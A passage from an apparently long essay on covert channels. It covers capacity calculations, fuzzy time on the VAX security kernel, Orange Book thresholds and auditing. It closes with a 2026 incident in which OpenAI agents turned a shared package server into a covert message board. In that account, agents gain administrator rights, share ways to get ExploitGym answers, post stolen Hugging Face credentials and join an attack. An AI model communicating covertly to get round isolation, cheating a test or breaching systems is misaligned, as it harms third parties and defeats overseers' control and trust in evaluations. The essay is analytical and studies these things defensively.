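The same equation applies to a channel that Moskowitz and colleagues found in a token ring network. Three stations with Low, Medium and High clearances pass around a token that gives its holder the right to transmit. If nobody transmits, the token returns to the Low station after three hops. If the Medium station sends the High station a message, which the policy allows, the token returns after six. The Medium station can therefore signal to Low by sending or withholding these messages, and its genuine messages to High act as noise.

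The rate also depends on how the receiver behaves. Moskowitz and Miller studied replies with random delays and a receiver that gives up after two ticks. If the receiver sends a new query every two ticks, regardless of when the reply arrives, it can obtain at most 0.5 bits per tick even without noise. If it sends the next query as soon as a reply arrives, the limit without noise is Millen's figure of 0.694 bits per tick.

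The amount of noise depends on the other users. Millen's 1987 paper *Covert Channel Capacity* describes a machine with two states that switches from one to the other whenever anyone gives it an input. The receiver looks at the state from time to time. Let q be the probability that everyone except the sender gives an even number of inputs in total between two looks. The capacity is then 1 − H(q) bits per look, where H(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. When even and odd are equally likely, the receiver learns nothing. But on the same machine, a receiver that knows or controls all those inputs can allow for them and learn one full bit per look.

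To convert this to bits per second, we need to know how often the receiver looks. If it looks too often, the sender has usually had no time to act, and if it looks very rarely, it may learn a full bit each time, but the rate will be close to zero.

### Why the estimate leaves out the obstacles

Developers therefore could not count on noise, and the guide tells them to calculate the maximum rate as though the sender and receiver were the only processes on the machine. Tsai and Gligor's analysis found that other processes could reduce a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but the reduction depends on the load and the kind of system. A sender can wait until nobody else is using the machine, and a developer who had subtracted the full 75% would then have understated the leak by a factor of four. Millen's two-state machine gives another reason for caution, since an attacker may control some of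 the processes that are supposed to supply the noise.

The estimate also assumes that synchronization takes no time. The sender has to know when the receiver has read a bit, and the receiver has to know when the next one is ready. Low may send messages up to High, so the receiver can openly signal that it is ready. The sender has to signal covertly, which takes time, unless the two processes have agreed on a timetable, as in the interquantum-time channel. Because the processes make these arrangements privately, an evaluator cannot predict how long synchronization will take and has to assume that the time is negligible.

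Developers also had to base their estimates on the fastest operations that could signal through the channel. The UNIX operation chsize takes 0.4 milliseconds to enlarge a file and 420 to shrink one, according to timings in Shieh (1999), *Estimating and Measuring Covert Channel Bandwidth in Multilevel Secure Operating Systems*. Only shrinking frees disk blocks, so an analyst who used the faster time for a channel that depends on freeing them would greatly overstate its rate. An overestimate is the safer error, but it can lead designers to add a longer delay than they need.

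Context switches are hard to time because each one changes the conditions for the next. The guide recommends keeping other processes to a minimum, repeating the measurement perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the smallest value. Developers should also record the machine's configuration so that evaluators can repeat the test. The amount of memory matters because a machine with too little spends time moving data to and from the disk, which makes every operation look slower.

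These assumptions can only raise the estimate, which is what an upper bound requires. A real attack that encounters noise or spends time on synchronization leaks more slowly than the bound. In Shieh's experiments, extra load and noise kept the measured maximum rates below the estimated ones.

The Tsai–Gligor formula has two other assumptions that work in the opposite direction. They are that 0s and 1s occur equally often and that each transfer carries one bit. As a counterexample to the second, Shieh describes a channel that uses process identifiers, the numbers that many systems assign to new processes in order. The sender creates some number of processes, and the receiver works out how many from the gap between the identifiers of two of its own processes. If the gap can take any of eight values, from zero to seven, one transfer carries three bits.

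Larger numbers take longer to send, but they spread the fixed time of a transfer over more bits. By Shieh's formula, if reading, set-up and context switches together take 50 times as long as creating one process, the best choice is to send five bits at a time, which about triples the rate of sending one. If they take 500 times as long, the best choice is seven bits, which gives 5.6 times the rate. Even these figures are low, because Shieh assumes every transfer takes as long as sending the largest possible number. An analyst who set b to 1 for this channel would report a rate several times lower than an attacker could achieve.

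### Using several channels together

A sender with access to more than one channel can combine them. In serial aggregation, it sets several variables before handing control to the receiver, so that all of them share one pair of context switches. If setting and reading a variable take 1 millisecond each and a context switch takes 0.5, as before, four variables carry four bits in 9 milliseconds. The rate rises from 333 to 444 bits per second, and it approaches 500 as the number of variables grows. Serial aggregation would barely speed up the upgraded directory channel, because in the estimate context switches account for only 6 of its 1,749 milliseconds.

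In parallel aggregation, several senders and receivers run on different processors at the same time. The guide approximates the combined rate by setting the context-switching time to zero and adding up the channels' rates, so four channels with the figures above would carry 2,000 bits per second. If the system does not run the pairs at the same time, the rate is the same as in serial aggregation.

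Adding up the channels can overstate the total when the variables depend on each other. In Shieh's example, the creat call checks whether there is a free inode, then whether the file is locked, then whether the file table has room, and it returns an error at the first failure. If there is no free inode, the caller learns nothing about the other two variables. The three variables therefore produce four distinguishable results, which carry two bits per call instead of three. In general, N variables checked in order carry log₂(N + 1) bits per call if all the results take the same time.

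The Orange Book neither required nor recommended that developers consider aggregation, though the guide advises it. Every channel in a system could meet a per-channel limit, and a sender using ten of them in parallel could still leak up to ten times that limit.

### Channels that soon stop working

Capacity is the average rate a channel can sustain if the sender uses it indefinitely. A transient channel transfers a fixed amount of data and then ceases to exist, so its capacity is zero however much it carries. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the example of a channel that transmits 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards. In another example, the first bit takes one tick and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks, but the average rate falls towards zero as the message grows, so this channel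 also has zero capacity.

The guide mentions transient channels briefly and describes them as a real threat only if they can leak a large volume of data. Millen expressed a similar priority in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said people really want to know whether someone can set up a recurrent channel that yields a large or unbounded amount of information, and he wished researchers paid more attention to such practical questions. Many formal models treat even a fraction of a bit as too much.

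Moskowitz and Kang argue that even a small leak can matter if the secret is short. They propose using a "small message criterion" alongside capacity. It states how long a message the system may leak, how quickly and how accurately. Ten bits might be tolerable over a week but not in a second, and a message that arrives too garbled to use might not count. Designers can tighten these limits for more sensitive data.

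Which measure matters more depends on what the system protects. A large archive is safe from a channel that stops after 100 bits. The 512-bit encryption key in Millen's example is less safe, because six such channels, each with a capacity of zero, could together carry all of it.

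## The VAX security kernel, and how channels were limited and audited

Once developers knew how fast a channel could run, they had to remove it, slow it down or record its use. Digital Equipment Corporation faced this choice in the 1980s with the VAX security kernel, which it designed for an A1 rating. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, software that divides one computer into several virtual machines, each running its own operating system as though it had the hardware to itself. It could stop a High virtual machine from sending data to a Low one, but the two still shared processors, memory and disks.

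The analysts found a fast version of the channel that arises when processors share a memory bus, the path to memory. Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes a sender that floods the bus with requests for a millisecond to signal a 1 and makes none for a millisecond to signal a 0. At that rate of 1,000 bits per second, a 512-bit encryption key would leak in about half a second.

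The team also studied a channel in the disk drive. A disk may choose the order in which it serves requests based on the position of its arm, so a request from a High process can change which of two Low requests finishes first. The receiver only has to observe the order, so it needs no clock. Millen recalls that John Wray, who worked on the kernel, called this a timing channel with a storage exploitation, and jokes that it might have been the reverse.

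### Fuzzy time

Wei-Ming Hu, an engineer at Digital, developed a set of techniques called "fuzzy time" to counter the hardware timing channels. A receiver can tell that the bus is slow only by comparing it with something else that keeps time. Hu's idea was to make every clock available to the receiver unreliable instead of changing the bus.

A program can use any regular event as a clock, such as a disk finishing an operation or data arriving from a device, so hiding the system clock would not have been enough. The kernel therefore held back all such events and delivered them together at the next tick of a "fuzzy clock", whose ticks came at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. It used separate random ticks to delay outgoing requests. Programs could still read the time of day, but the kernel updated it only at these ticks and rounded it to the nearest tenth of a second.

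Gray explains that this slowed the bus channel in two ways. First, the receiver got about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000 or more. A sender could make each reading carry several bits by using many different levels of bus traffic, but getting back to 1,000 bits per second would take 20 bits per reading, or about a million distinguishable levels. Second, each processor had its own fuzzy clock, so the sender could not tell when the receiver's next reading would begin or end.

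Hu reported that fuzzy time cut the channel's bandwidth from more than 1,000 bits per second to less than 10. Fuzzy time used 5% to 6% of the processor's capacity in benchmarks that ran several programs at once.

The figure of less than ten bits per second came from an experiment. Hu and Wray told Gray that the analysts had written a sender and a receiver and timed them on the real system. Such a test shows the channel's capacity is at least the measured rate, but a more skilful attacker might send data faster. Evaluators needed an upper bound, but Hu believed nobody could feasibly calculate one.

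Gray tried and came to the same conclusion, while calling it an open research problem. The capacity is hard to calculate because each reading depends on how long ago the last tick came and on everything the sender has done since, so the analyst has to consider whole sequences of signals. A sender that chooses between two levels of traffic every millisecond has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences in a tenth of a second. Calculating the capacity for even that short period would mean finding the best probability for each one.

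Trostle (1993) modeled a fuzzy time system mathematically and predicted a covert channel of roughly 50 bits per second with the VAX kernel's 20-millisecond ticks, or about one bit per tick. This prediction is compatible with Hu's measurement, which concerned one way of using the bus, but it suggests that fuzzy time left faster channels elsewhere. Trostle proposed several countermeasures, including a redesign of the scheduler, which decides when each process runs.

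Fuzzy time had other drawbacks that the benchmarks did not measure. Gray points out that it could rule out real-time applications, which need an accurate clock. Every disk request and reply had to wait for a tick, which must have lengthened response times for programs such as databases. The kernel also used up random numbers so quickly that its designers settled for a lower-quality generator. An attacker who could predict the generator's output, or reconstruct it later, could undo much of the protection.

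Gray proposed an alternative called probabilistic partitioning. Every 10 milliseconds, a central random number generator would put the bus in a secure mode, which blocks the channel, or an ordinary mode, which allows it. The designer could choose how often each mode occurred and calculate the channel's resulting capacity. Choosing the secure mode every time would close the channel but reduce performance the most. Programs would still have an accurate clock, and the scheme would need fewer random numbers.

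### The Pump

Fuzzy time also interfered with communication that the policy allowed. Low processes may send data to High ones, but a fast link in that direction would let a Low process receiving a covert message tell the High sender exactly when each of its clock ticks arrived. The VAX kernel's designers therefore planned to make reads of shared memory fuzzy too. Gray notes that some database designs depend on High processes reading Low data quickly.

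Even a plain message from Low to High creates a covert channel in the other direction. For reliable delivery, the High system has to send the Low system an acknowledgement. Its content can be fixed in advance, but a Trojan horse in the High system can choose when to send it. If the Trojan horse acknowledges each message after either one tick or two, it has the same channel as the job server in the previous section, with a capacity of 0.694 bits per tick.

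The Naval Research Laboratory's Pump puts a buffer between the Low system and the High system. The Low system sends a message to the buffer, and the Pump acknowledges it after a random delay. The High system collects the message separately, so the Low system never receives the High system's own acknowledgement. Millen says he would have called this "fuzzy delivery".

The Pump bases the average delay on how quickly the High system has been collecting messages, because otherwise the buffer would overflow if messages came in faster than they went out. A Trojan horse can still signal by working slowly for long enough to shift this average, or by letting the buffer fill up so that the Low system has to wait. The Pump limits how fast the High system can signal through the timing of acknowledgements, but it does not remove channels through any processor or disk the two systems share.

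### The Orange Book's thresholds

The Orange Book set no binding limit on how fast a channel could be. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, one of its later sections, offered figures that developers could aim for. The National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide combines them into a policy:

| Maximum bandwidth | Recommended handling |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too high for a system that anyone calls secure |
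| Over 1 bit per second | Eliminate the channel or reduce it to 1 bit per second or less, wherever possible, and audit its use |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Eliminate it if possible, and otherwise audit its use |
| Under 0.1 bits per second | Accept it |

The figure of 100 bits per second came from computer terminals, many of which ran at about that speed. According to the guideline, a system hardly deserves to be called secure if it can leak information as fast as an ordinary device prints it. Millen identifies the terminals as ASR-33 teletypes, few of which remained when he wrote in 1999. He adds that it was hard to still consider 100 bits per second high when hardware channels ran at thousands of bits per second and were nearly unavoidable.

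The limit of 1 bit per second was a compromise between security and performance. Every multilevel system has slow channels deep in its design, and removing them could be very expensive or slow down legitimate users. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* accepts channels under 1 bit per second in most settings. Auditing slows a system much less, so the guideline calls for the ability to audit any channel that might exceed 1 bit in ten seconds. Administrators could then detect a serious leak and deal with the people responsible.

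By these figures, the bus channel in the VAX kernel started at more than ten times the 100 bits per second that counted as high. Fuzzy time cut the measured rate to well below that, but a channel running at just under 10 bits per second would still be well above the target of 1.

### Removing a channel or slowing it down

Eliminating a channel usually means stopping processes from sharing something. For example, if a channel works by exhausting memory, the system can give each security level a fixed portion, but one level may then run short while another's portion sits unused. Other resources are easier to divide. The National Computer Security Center's guide mentions the names that UNIX processes use to find each other's message queues, which a system can keep separate for each level with little loss of performance.

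Processors that share a bus can take turns by security level, though they cannot each have their own part of it. The guide describes a mode in which two processes may run at the same time only if they have the same level, which makes the bus channel harmless. In the worst case, when every waiting process has a different level, all but one processor stand idle, so the guide suggests letting administrators turn the mode on and off. Millen writes that Norman Proctor and Peter Neumann proposed a design for sharing data efficiently from a disk server with no covert channels, but that nobody built it.

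Where developers could not remove a channel, they could add noise or delay. Noise works well for the process identifier channel from the previous section, which the National Computer Security Center's guide puts at 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning unused identifiers at random instead of in order can reduce the rate to almost nothing, with very little overhead.

Delays work well against channels that signal through errors, such as a full table. These errors are rare in normal use, so the system can delay each one without bothering many people. Creating a process is an everyday operation, so delaying it would slow everyone down.

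Delaying errors slows an attacker less than one might expect, because the attacker can use errors sparingly. In the inode table channel from the previous section, a failure to open a file signals a 1. If the designers added two seconds to every such failure, the Tsai–Gligor estimate would fall from 47 bits per second to 0.98, just within the guideline. But by Millen's method, the capacity would still be 2.5 bits per second, because the attacker could send mostly fast 0s and only an occasional slow 1. Reducing that capacity to 1 bit per second would take a delay of about 6.3 seconds.

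Designers also had to decide where in the code to put the delay. Near the interface, they could choose the shortest adequate delay for each operation, but they had to change many operations. The same error message can also come from more than one channel. When creat fails in UNIX, for example, the information available near the interface may not show which table was full. Deeper in the system, a single function handles each resource, so one delay covers every route to it. But that delay has to be long enough for the fastest operation that can signal through the resource, so slower operations wait longer than necessary.

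The guide recommends delays that administrators can adjust, since the same operating system may run on faster hardware later. Millen describes a simple version, a setting that adds a chosen number of milliseconds to every system call. A long enough delay would reduce the channels to any desired rate, but it would also slow the machine.

### Setting the limit by the threat

In the National Computer Security Center's guide, Gligor doubts that fixed thresholds make sense. The figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second were based on a judgement about what most sites could tolerate, without any analysis of what an attacker might steal. The tolerable rate can vary widely.

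In one example, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 × 512 pixels of 8 bits, or about 2.1 million bits. A channel running at 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" rate, would take about 200 seconds to leak one image. In an hour it would leak 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an audit would probably catch anyone who used it for longer. Gligor concludes that this site could tolerate such a channel. Information about where the images came from might be more sensitive, and trusted software may have to process it separately.

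In the other example, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for an eight-hour session. A channel running at 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in less than 11 minutes, leaving the attacker most of the session to use it. Auditors might well miss such a brief leak. Gligor suggests limiting channels in this system to 0.002 bits per second. At that rate, a key would take almost nine hours to leak and would expire before the leak was complete.

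The acceptable leak rate also depends on who can use the system. If it holds only Secret and Top Secret data and every user is cleared to at least Secret, a leak between those two levels may be tolerable at rates that would be unacceptable on a machine with uncleared users.

Some channels are also more practical for an attacker than others of the same speed. The guide estimates that the processor-scheduling channels could carry 5 to 300 bits per second, far more than the upgraded directory channel. But they are much harder to use, because the attacker has little control over scheduling and background processes add noise, so the guide considers the directory channel more likely to attract an attacker. However, a noiseless channel is easier to audit correctly, so an attacker might choose a noisy one to reduce the risk of discovery.

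A product evaluator cannot know all this about the eventual customers, so the guide leaves the limits to accreditors, the officials who approve a system for use at a particular site.

### What an audit could record

Auditing leaves the channel open but is meant to deter people from using it. The Orange Book required a B2 system to be able to audit the events that someone could use to exploit a storage channel. At B3, the system also had to alert an administrator when suspicious events accumulated. Neither class required sites to turn on covert channel auditing, and the National Computer Security Center's guide acknowledges that this weakens the deterrent.

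An ordinary audit record of the period listed the process, the object it used, their security levels, the type of operation and whether it succeeded. This was often too little to identify a channel. For example, the record of a successful creat call did not show whether the call took the last free inode or emptied an existing file, and these affect different variables. According to the guide, developers should add the channel's variable to the record. The records also have to identify the sender and receiver unambiguously and cover every path through the code that can change or view the variable, so that nobody can bypass the audit.

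In the upgraded directory channel, a 1 would appear in the records as a High process creating a file and a Low process failing to remove the directory. Both events are ordinary, and the clean-up program described earlier, which tries to remove every directory it finds, would produce the same failures. One failed rmdir doesn't prove a leak, though an auditor might become suspicious if the pattern repeated hundreds of times. Auditors would raise false alarms if they accused people on this kind of evidence, and would miss real leaks if they ignored it.

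The auditor may also be unable to tell which process is the sender, because many operations can both change a variable and reveal its value, depending on their arguments and the state of the system. Several channels may share an operation. If an operation makes several checks in order, an error at a later check reveals that the earlier ones succeeded. The separate records for each variable may then look like noise, even though together they carry a message. Shieh and Gligor's solutions for these cases on Secure Xenix require the auditor to keep additional information.

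Auditors can rarely tell what leaked, even from a complete record, because the sender can encrypt the data first and encrypted data looks random. They can confidently dismiss a pattern as noise only if it is an unbroken string of 0s or 1s. Once auditors establish that somebody used a channel, they can estimate its speed and therefore how much information it could have carried.

Some timing channels are impractical to audit. Processors use the memory bus constantly, for example, and the operating system takes no part in individual requests, so it has nothing to record. The Orange Book required auditing only for storage channels. Developers had to report the bandwidth of any known storage channel that their audit could not detect, so that accreditors would know about it.

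### What a test had to show

A B2 developer also had to test whether the countermeasures worked and document the results. The bandwidth estimate was for the channel without countermeasures, but for the test the developer had to measure the channel on the finished system, with delays or other countermeasures in place. Testing could also confirm that a potential channel was real and that the settings administrators could adjust had the intended effect.

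In a test on Secure Xenix, the upgraded directory channel sent the letter "c" at half a bit per second, which proved that it worked despite the delay. The test alone could not rule out a method faster than 1 bit per second. The capacity calculated from the timings, 0.744 bits per second, does rule it out, provided that the analyst identified the fastest operations and a realistic scenario. The channel therefore met the guideline of 1 bit per second, but it was still fast enough to require auditing.

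The test also gives a rough idea of how much the delay reduced the channel's capacity. If a failed rmdir had taken 180 milliseconds, like a successful one, the Tsai–Gligor estimate would have been about 3 bits per second instead of 0.572. The VAX kernel's developers, by contrast, had a measured rate for the bus channel but no calculated capacity to compare it with.

### The end of the kernel and the Orange Book

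Digital cancelled the VAX security kernel before its developers had added shared memory between virtual machines. Two decades later, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012), in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*, discussed what the project taught about access control, building a system in layers and verifying its security.

Researchers also returned to fuzzy time after the kernel project ended. In *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011) considered it for cloud computing, where virtual machines belonging to different customers may share a processor's cache. One customer's machine can use precise timing to learn what another's is doing. The paper deals with Xen, a virtual machine monitor for x86 processors, which have a counter that advances with every cycle. This counter gives programs a far more precise clock than Hu had allowed on the VAX.

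The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, replaced the Orange Book around the end of the 1990s. Its second version kept covert channel analysis as a separate requirement for the top three of its seven assurance levels. The third version, in the mid-2000s, dropped this requirement and left covert channels to the general search for vulnerabilities.

Interest in the subject had already declined by then. The entire abstract of Millen's 1999 history is "Covert channels emerged in mystery and departed in confusion." Millen writes that developers used the automated flow analyzers only a few times, because the tools worked on formal specifications and "no real programmer liked to write formal specifications". The shared resource matrix was more popular because an analyst could fill one in from little more than a list of commands.

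## The package repository that OpenAI's agents used as a message board

In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other began leaving notes on a server they all used to install software. OpenAI replaced the server in early July, but within three days agents were exchanging messages on the new one. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had used the new message board. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

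Two accounts of the incident appeared on August 26. One was OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), presents findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They couldn't read it all, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They warn that it made mistakes and that they could not rule out deception. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their account.

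### From a stray note to 70,000 messages

OpenAI ran each agent in a container, a closed computing environment whose network access OpenAI controlled. Many tasks require an agent to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog. Agents could download packages from it without contacting the public internet, and many agents used the same login.

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another container might have the file and saved a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents probing the server found notes like this and began adding their own. According to OpenAI, the agents needed only the login it had given them and did not exploit any vulnerability.

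Around May 26, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board. On June 27, a security tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Staff traced the scan to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities, and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. It continued until the agents' traffic brought the server down on July 4.

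OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator rights on the server. It took the server offline, started a new one, withdrew the shared login from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make. Replacing the server erased all the old notes. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, and evaluations resumed on July 7.

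The next day, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 found that it could create directories on the new server. At first it only tested what the server would accept. About seven hours later, it concluded that its ExploitGym task was impossible. It had noticed that many other agents were using the same server, so it created a directory whose name was a request for help. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01 UTC, but that was probably one of the tests, since Wijk and colleagues date the request for help to about 23:00.

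Within three hours of the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the total was over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI shut the board down on July 20, after another alert led it to connect its agents with the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

### A matrix for the repository

Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, which shows the operations that can modify (M) or reference (R) each attribute of a shared resource, would have listed this channel. The version below covers five operations that agents used on Artifactory:

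| Attribute | Fetch a package or page | Write a file | Create a directory | Set a property | List or read entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of uploaded files | R | M | | | R |
| Names of directories | | | M | | R |
| Names of items in the cache | R, M | | | | R |
| Property fields of cached items | | | | M | R |

Fetching an item both references and modifies the cache, because the server checks for a copy and stores one if it has none. Every row contains both an M and an R, and OpenAI's policy allowed no flow between runs in either direction, so an analyst could not dismiss any row as legal. All four are potential channels.

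Agents used all four. They left notes in files in May and put messages in directory names in July. Some wrote in the property fields, both before and after OpenAI replaced the server. On July 8, hours before PHASEONE10841 asked for help, other agents were exchanging messages by requesting pages with made-up names from a software hosting service, because Artifactory stored the names in its cache, where other agents could read them.

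This matrix is easier to fill in now than it would have been in April. An analyst who thought of Artifactory only as a place to get packages might have left out the columns for creating directories and setting properties, as happened with the Xenix manuals. But any description of the server would have included fetching packages and reading the cache, and those two columns are enough to show that the runs were not isolated, because even before any of them tried to communicate, agents could see what others were downloading.

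The matrix also suggests two fixes. If OpenAI had filled a package server in advance and let agents only read from it, no column would contain an M, but agents could not have installed anything OpenAI had left out. Alternatively, each run could have had its own cache, though this would have meant downloading the same packages thousands of times. Runs that still shared a machine could also have used its load as a timing channel. OpenAI's repairs in July addressed the route to administrator rights but left directory names open as a channel. After July 20, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment.

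### A covert channel or an access-control flaw?

OpenAI intended the runs not to communicate with each other, so the message board was a covert storage channel by the criterion in the National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide. This holds even though the agents wrote in abbreviated English and did little to hide their messages.

However, the guide assumes that the system enforces a mandatory policy, and Artifactory did not enforce any separation between runs. Wijk and colleagues understand that JFrog did not design Artifactory to stop users from communicating, and that an agent could create a directory with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. When one agent wrote to a shared folder and another read from it, Artifactory's rules allowed both actions.

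The notes in files and directory names were therefore possible mainly because of an access-control flaw. As with the guide's text editor, an indirect route was unnecessary because a direct one was available. If the server had labelled each file and directory with the run that created it and refused access to other runs, neither method would have worked.

The made-up page names come closer to a classical covert channel. The sender only asked to read a page, and the name stayed in the cache as a side effect. The cache is meant to let one run reuse what another has fetched, and labelling cached items by run would defeat that purpose. Designers would have to choose between security and performance, as they did with the VAX kernel's memory bus.

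The distinction affects which remedy is appropriate. Evaluators tolerated some slow covert channels, but they would not have accepted a shared folder open to processes that the policy kept apart, however slowly those processes used it.

### How fast the board carried information

Neither investigation calculated a rate for the board, but a rough illustration is possible. Suppose that agents sent 70,000 messages of 200 characters each in the 128 hours from 16:01 on July 8 to the end of July 13. At 8 bits per character, the raw rate is

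70,000 × 200 × 8 / (128 × 3,600) ≈ 240 bits per second

English text is so predictable that it carries only about 1 to 1.5 bits of information per character, which reduces the rate to roughly 30 to 45 bits per second. This estimate assumes 200 characters per message, but the messages that Wijk and colleagues quote range from about 50 characters to more than 200. The messages' abbreviations and code names are harder to predict than ordinary prose, so each character may carry more information.

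A rate of 30 to 45 bits per second is below the Orange Book's threshold of 100 for a high rate, but at least 30 times the target of 1 bit per second.

The estimate leaves out most of the traffic because it counts each file as one message. Agents had to split files into pieces that would fit in directory names, so 5,161 files took up 972,978 entries. Most of the files were compressed, so they contained little redundancy, and the agents generally used an encoding that carries 6 bits per character. If these entries also averaged 200 characters, the files alone account for about 2,500 bits per second, or somewhat less after allowing for the labels on each piece. That is about 25 times the "high" rate. The board's capacity may have been much greater, since this figure covers only what the agents sent.

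Slowing the board would have achieved less than these figures suggest. Within an hour of the first request for help, an agent posted a 52-character message about how ExploitGym probably generated its answers. Other agents confirmed the idea, which gave them a way to work out the answer to any task. At 1 bit per second, the message would have taken about a minute to send. At that rate, the board could still have carried at least 1,500 messages of 200 characters over 128 hours. A limit on the size of a leak, like Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion, would suit this case better than a limit on the rate.

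The rate also doesn't reflect how many agents read each message. On July 10, an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials, and every agent on the board could use them.

### Senders that search for channels

If designers closed a classical covert channel, the attacker had to write and implant another program, whereas OpenAI's agents could look for another channel themselves. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined begin on the evening of July 7, and about a day later agents had two working message boards on the new server. The agents also used an outside file-sharing service, datasets on Hugging Face, and at least one other cache. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorized communication on Artifactory.

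This makes it risky to assume, as the 1993 guide did, that attackers will prefer channels that are easy to use. Agents that try one operation after another may find any channel in the matrix, and once one succeeds, it can tell the others.

The agents were looking for help with tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Removing impossible tasks should therefore make agents search for channels less often. Defenders did not have this option against a deliberate attacker. But removing the tasks would not limit how much an agent could send once it found a channel.

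### How strangers agreed on a convention

In a classical storage channel, the people who wrote the sender and receiver had agreed on how the two would start communicating and stay synchronized. PHASEONE10841 did not know who would read its request, and the agents that read it were not expecting a message.

Agents could communicate without prior arrangement because any agent could list the cache's contents. PHASEONE10841 began its message with "zz", and other agents did the same. Wijk and colleagues believe the convention spread because the tool that agents used to read the cache sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages at the top. Agents soon added their own names, the names of recipients and a label to use in replies.

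Some later conventions arose more than once. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a directory as its personal mailbox, but nobody left anything in it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the main list had become too long. This mailbox received messages, and the practice spread. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed a total of 429 messages.

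Schroeder de Witt's argument that outsiders cannot predict the conventions of learned models fits these cases, since nobody could have guessed "zz" in advance. But a person who looked at the board could read much of it. Some messages seemed too brief for an outsider to understand, yet other agents responded to them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this happened because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

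Agents also used the board to send each other instructions. An agent that took over PHASEONE10841's work sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack on Hugging Face accelerated, over 90% joined in. Unlike the Trojan horse in the 1993 guide's accounts-payable example, these agents had no instructions from a programmer to obey the sender, but decided to act on a stranger's request after reading it.

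### What an audit could have found

OpenAI had much better evidence than the auditors of classical covert channels. The cache that held the main board contained about 20 million entries by July 20. About 1.2 million of them began with "zz", and Wijk and colleagues estimate that less than 5% of the rest came from legitimate use. Anyone who compared the cache with a normal list of packages should have seen that something was wrong.

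In *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, says he does not understand why AI companies fail to analyze their agents' logs, which he considers basic monitoring. But the staff who responded to the alert on June 27 did find the message board, and the run continued anyway. An alert is useful only if the person who receives it knows what to do, and OpenAI now plans to define in advance which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation, including unauthorized coordination between runs.

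OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of agents' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what the incident looked like when it made this assessment, so the assessment is weak evidence that the monitor would catch an unfamiliar channel.

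### A habit that training reinforced

Unlike a Trojan horse, which someone implants, this behaviour came from training, according to OpenAI. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents improvised their own channels during training even when OpenAI had not enabled the tool.

These channels often began by accident. An agent would write a note in shared infrastructure as a memory aid or to test how a system worked. Another agent would find the note, infer that others were present and start using the same place to communicate. OpenAI says training then reinforced the behaviour. It describes agents embedding messages in web addresses listed on a shared index page. In its made-up example, an agent gives its answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another.

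OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident and measured how often agents communicated without authorization. Serious cases, such as sharing data that OpenAI did not intend agents to share, rose sharply during training, but a monitor that only counted incidents would have missed the change because the overall rate stayed roughly constant.

This evidence comes from a single training run and from OpenAI alone, because the independent investigation did not cover the causes in training. It also depends on agents having described their actions in their chains of thought. OpenAI believes the habit generalized from the collaboration tool. A more direct test would be to train a similar model without the tool and check whether the habit still appeared.

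If OpenAI is right, changing the server could not have solved the problem. The agents that built the July board had trained while the earlier board was in use. They lost the old notes, but the training had already changed the models. PHASEONE10841's reasoning reads as if it came up with the idea of a message board on its own, so training may have made agents more likely to think of one without teaching them a specific method.

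### Agents on public wikis

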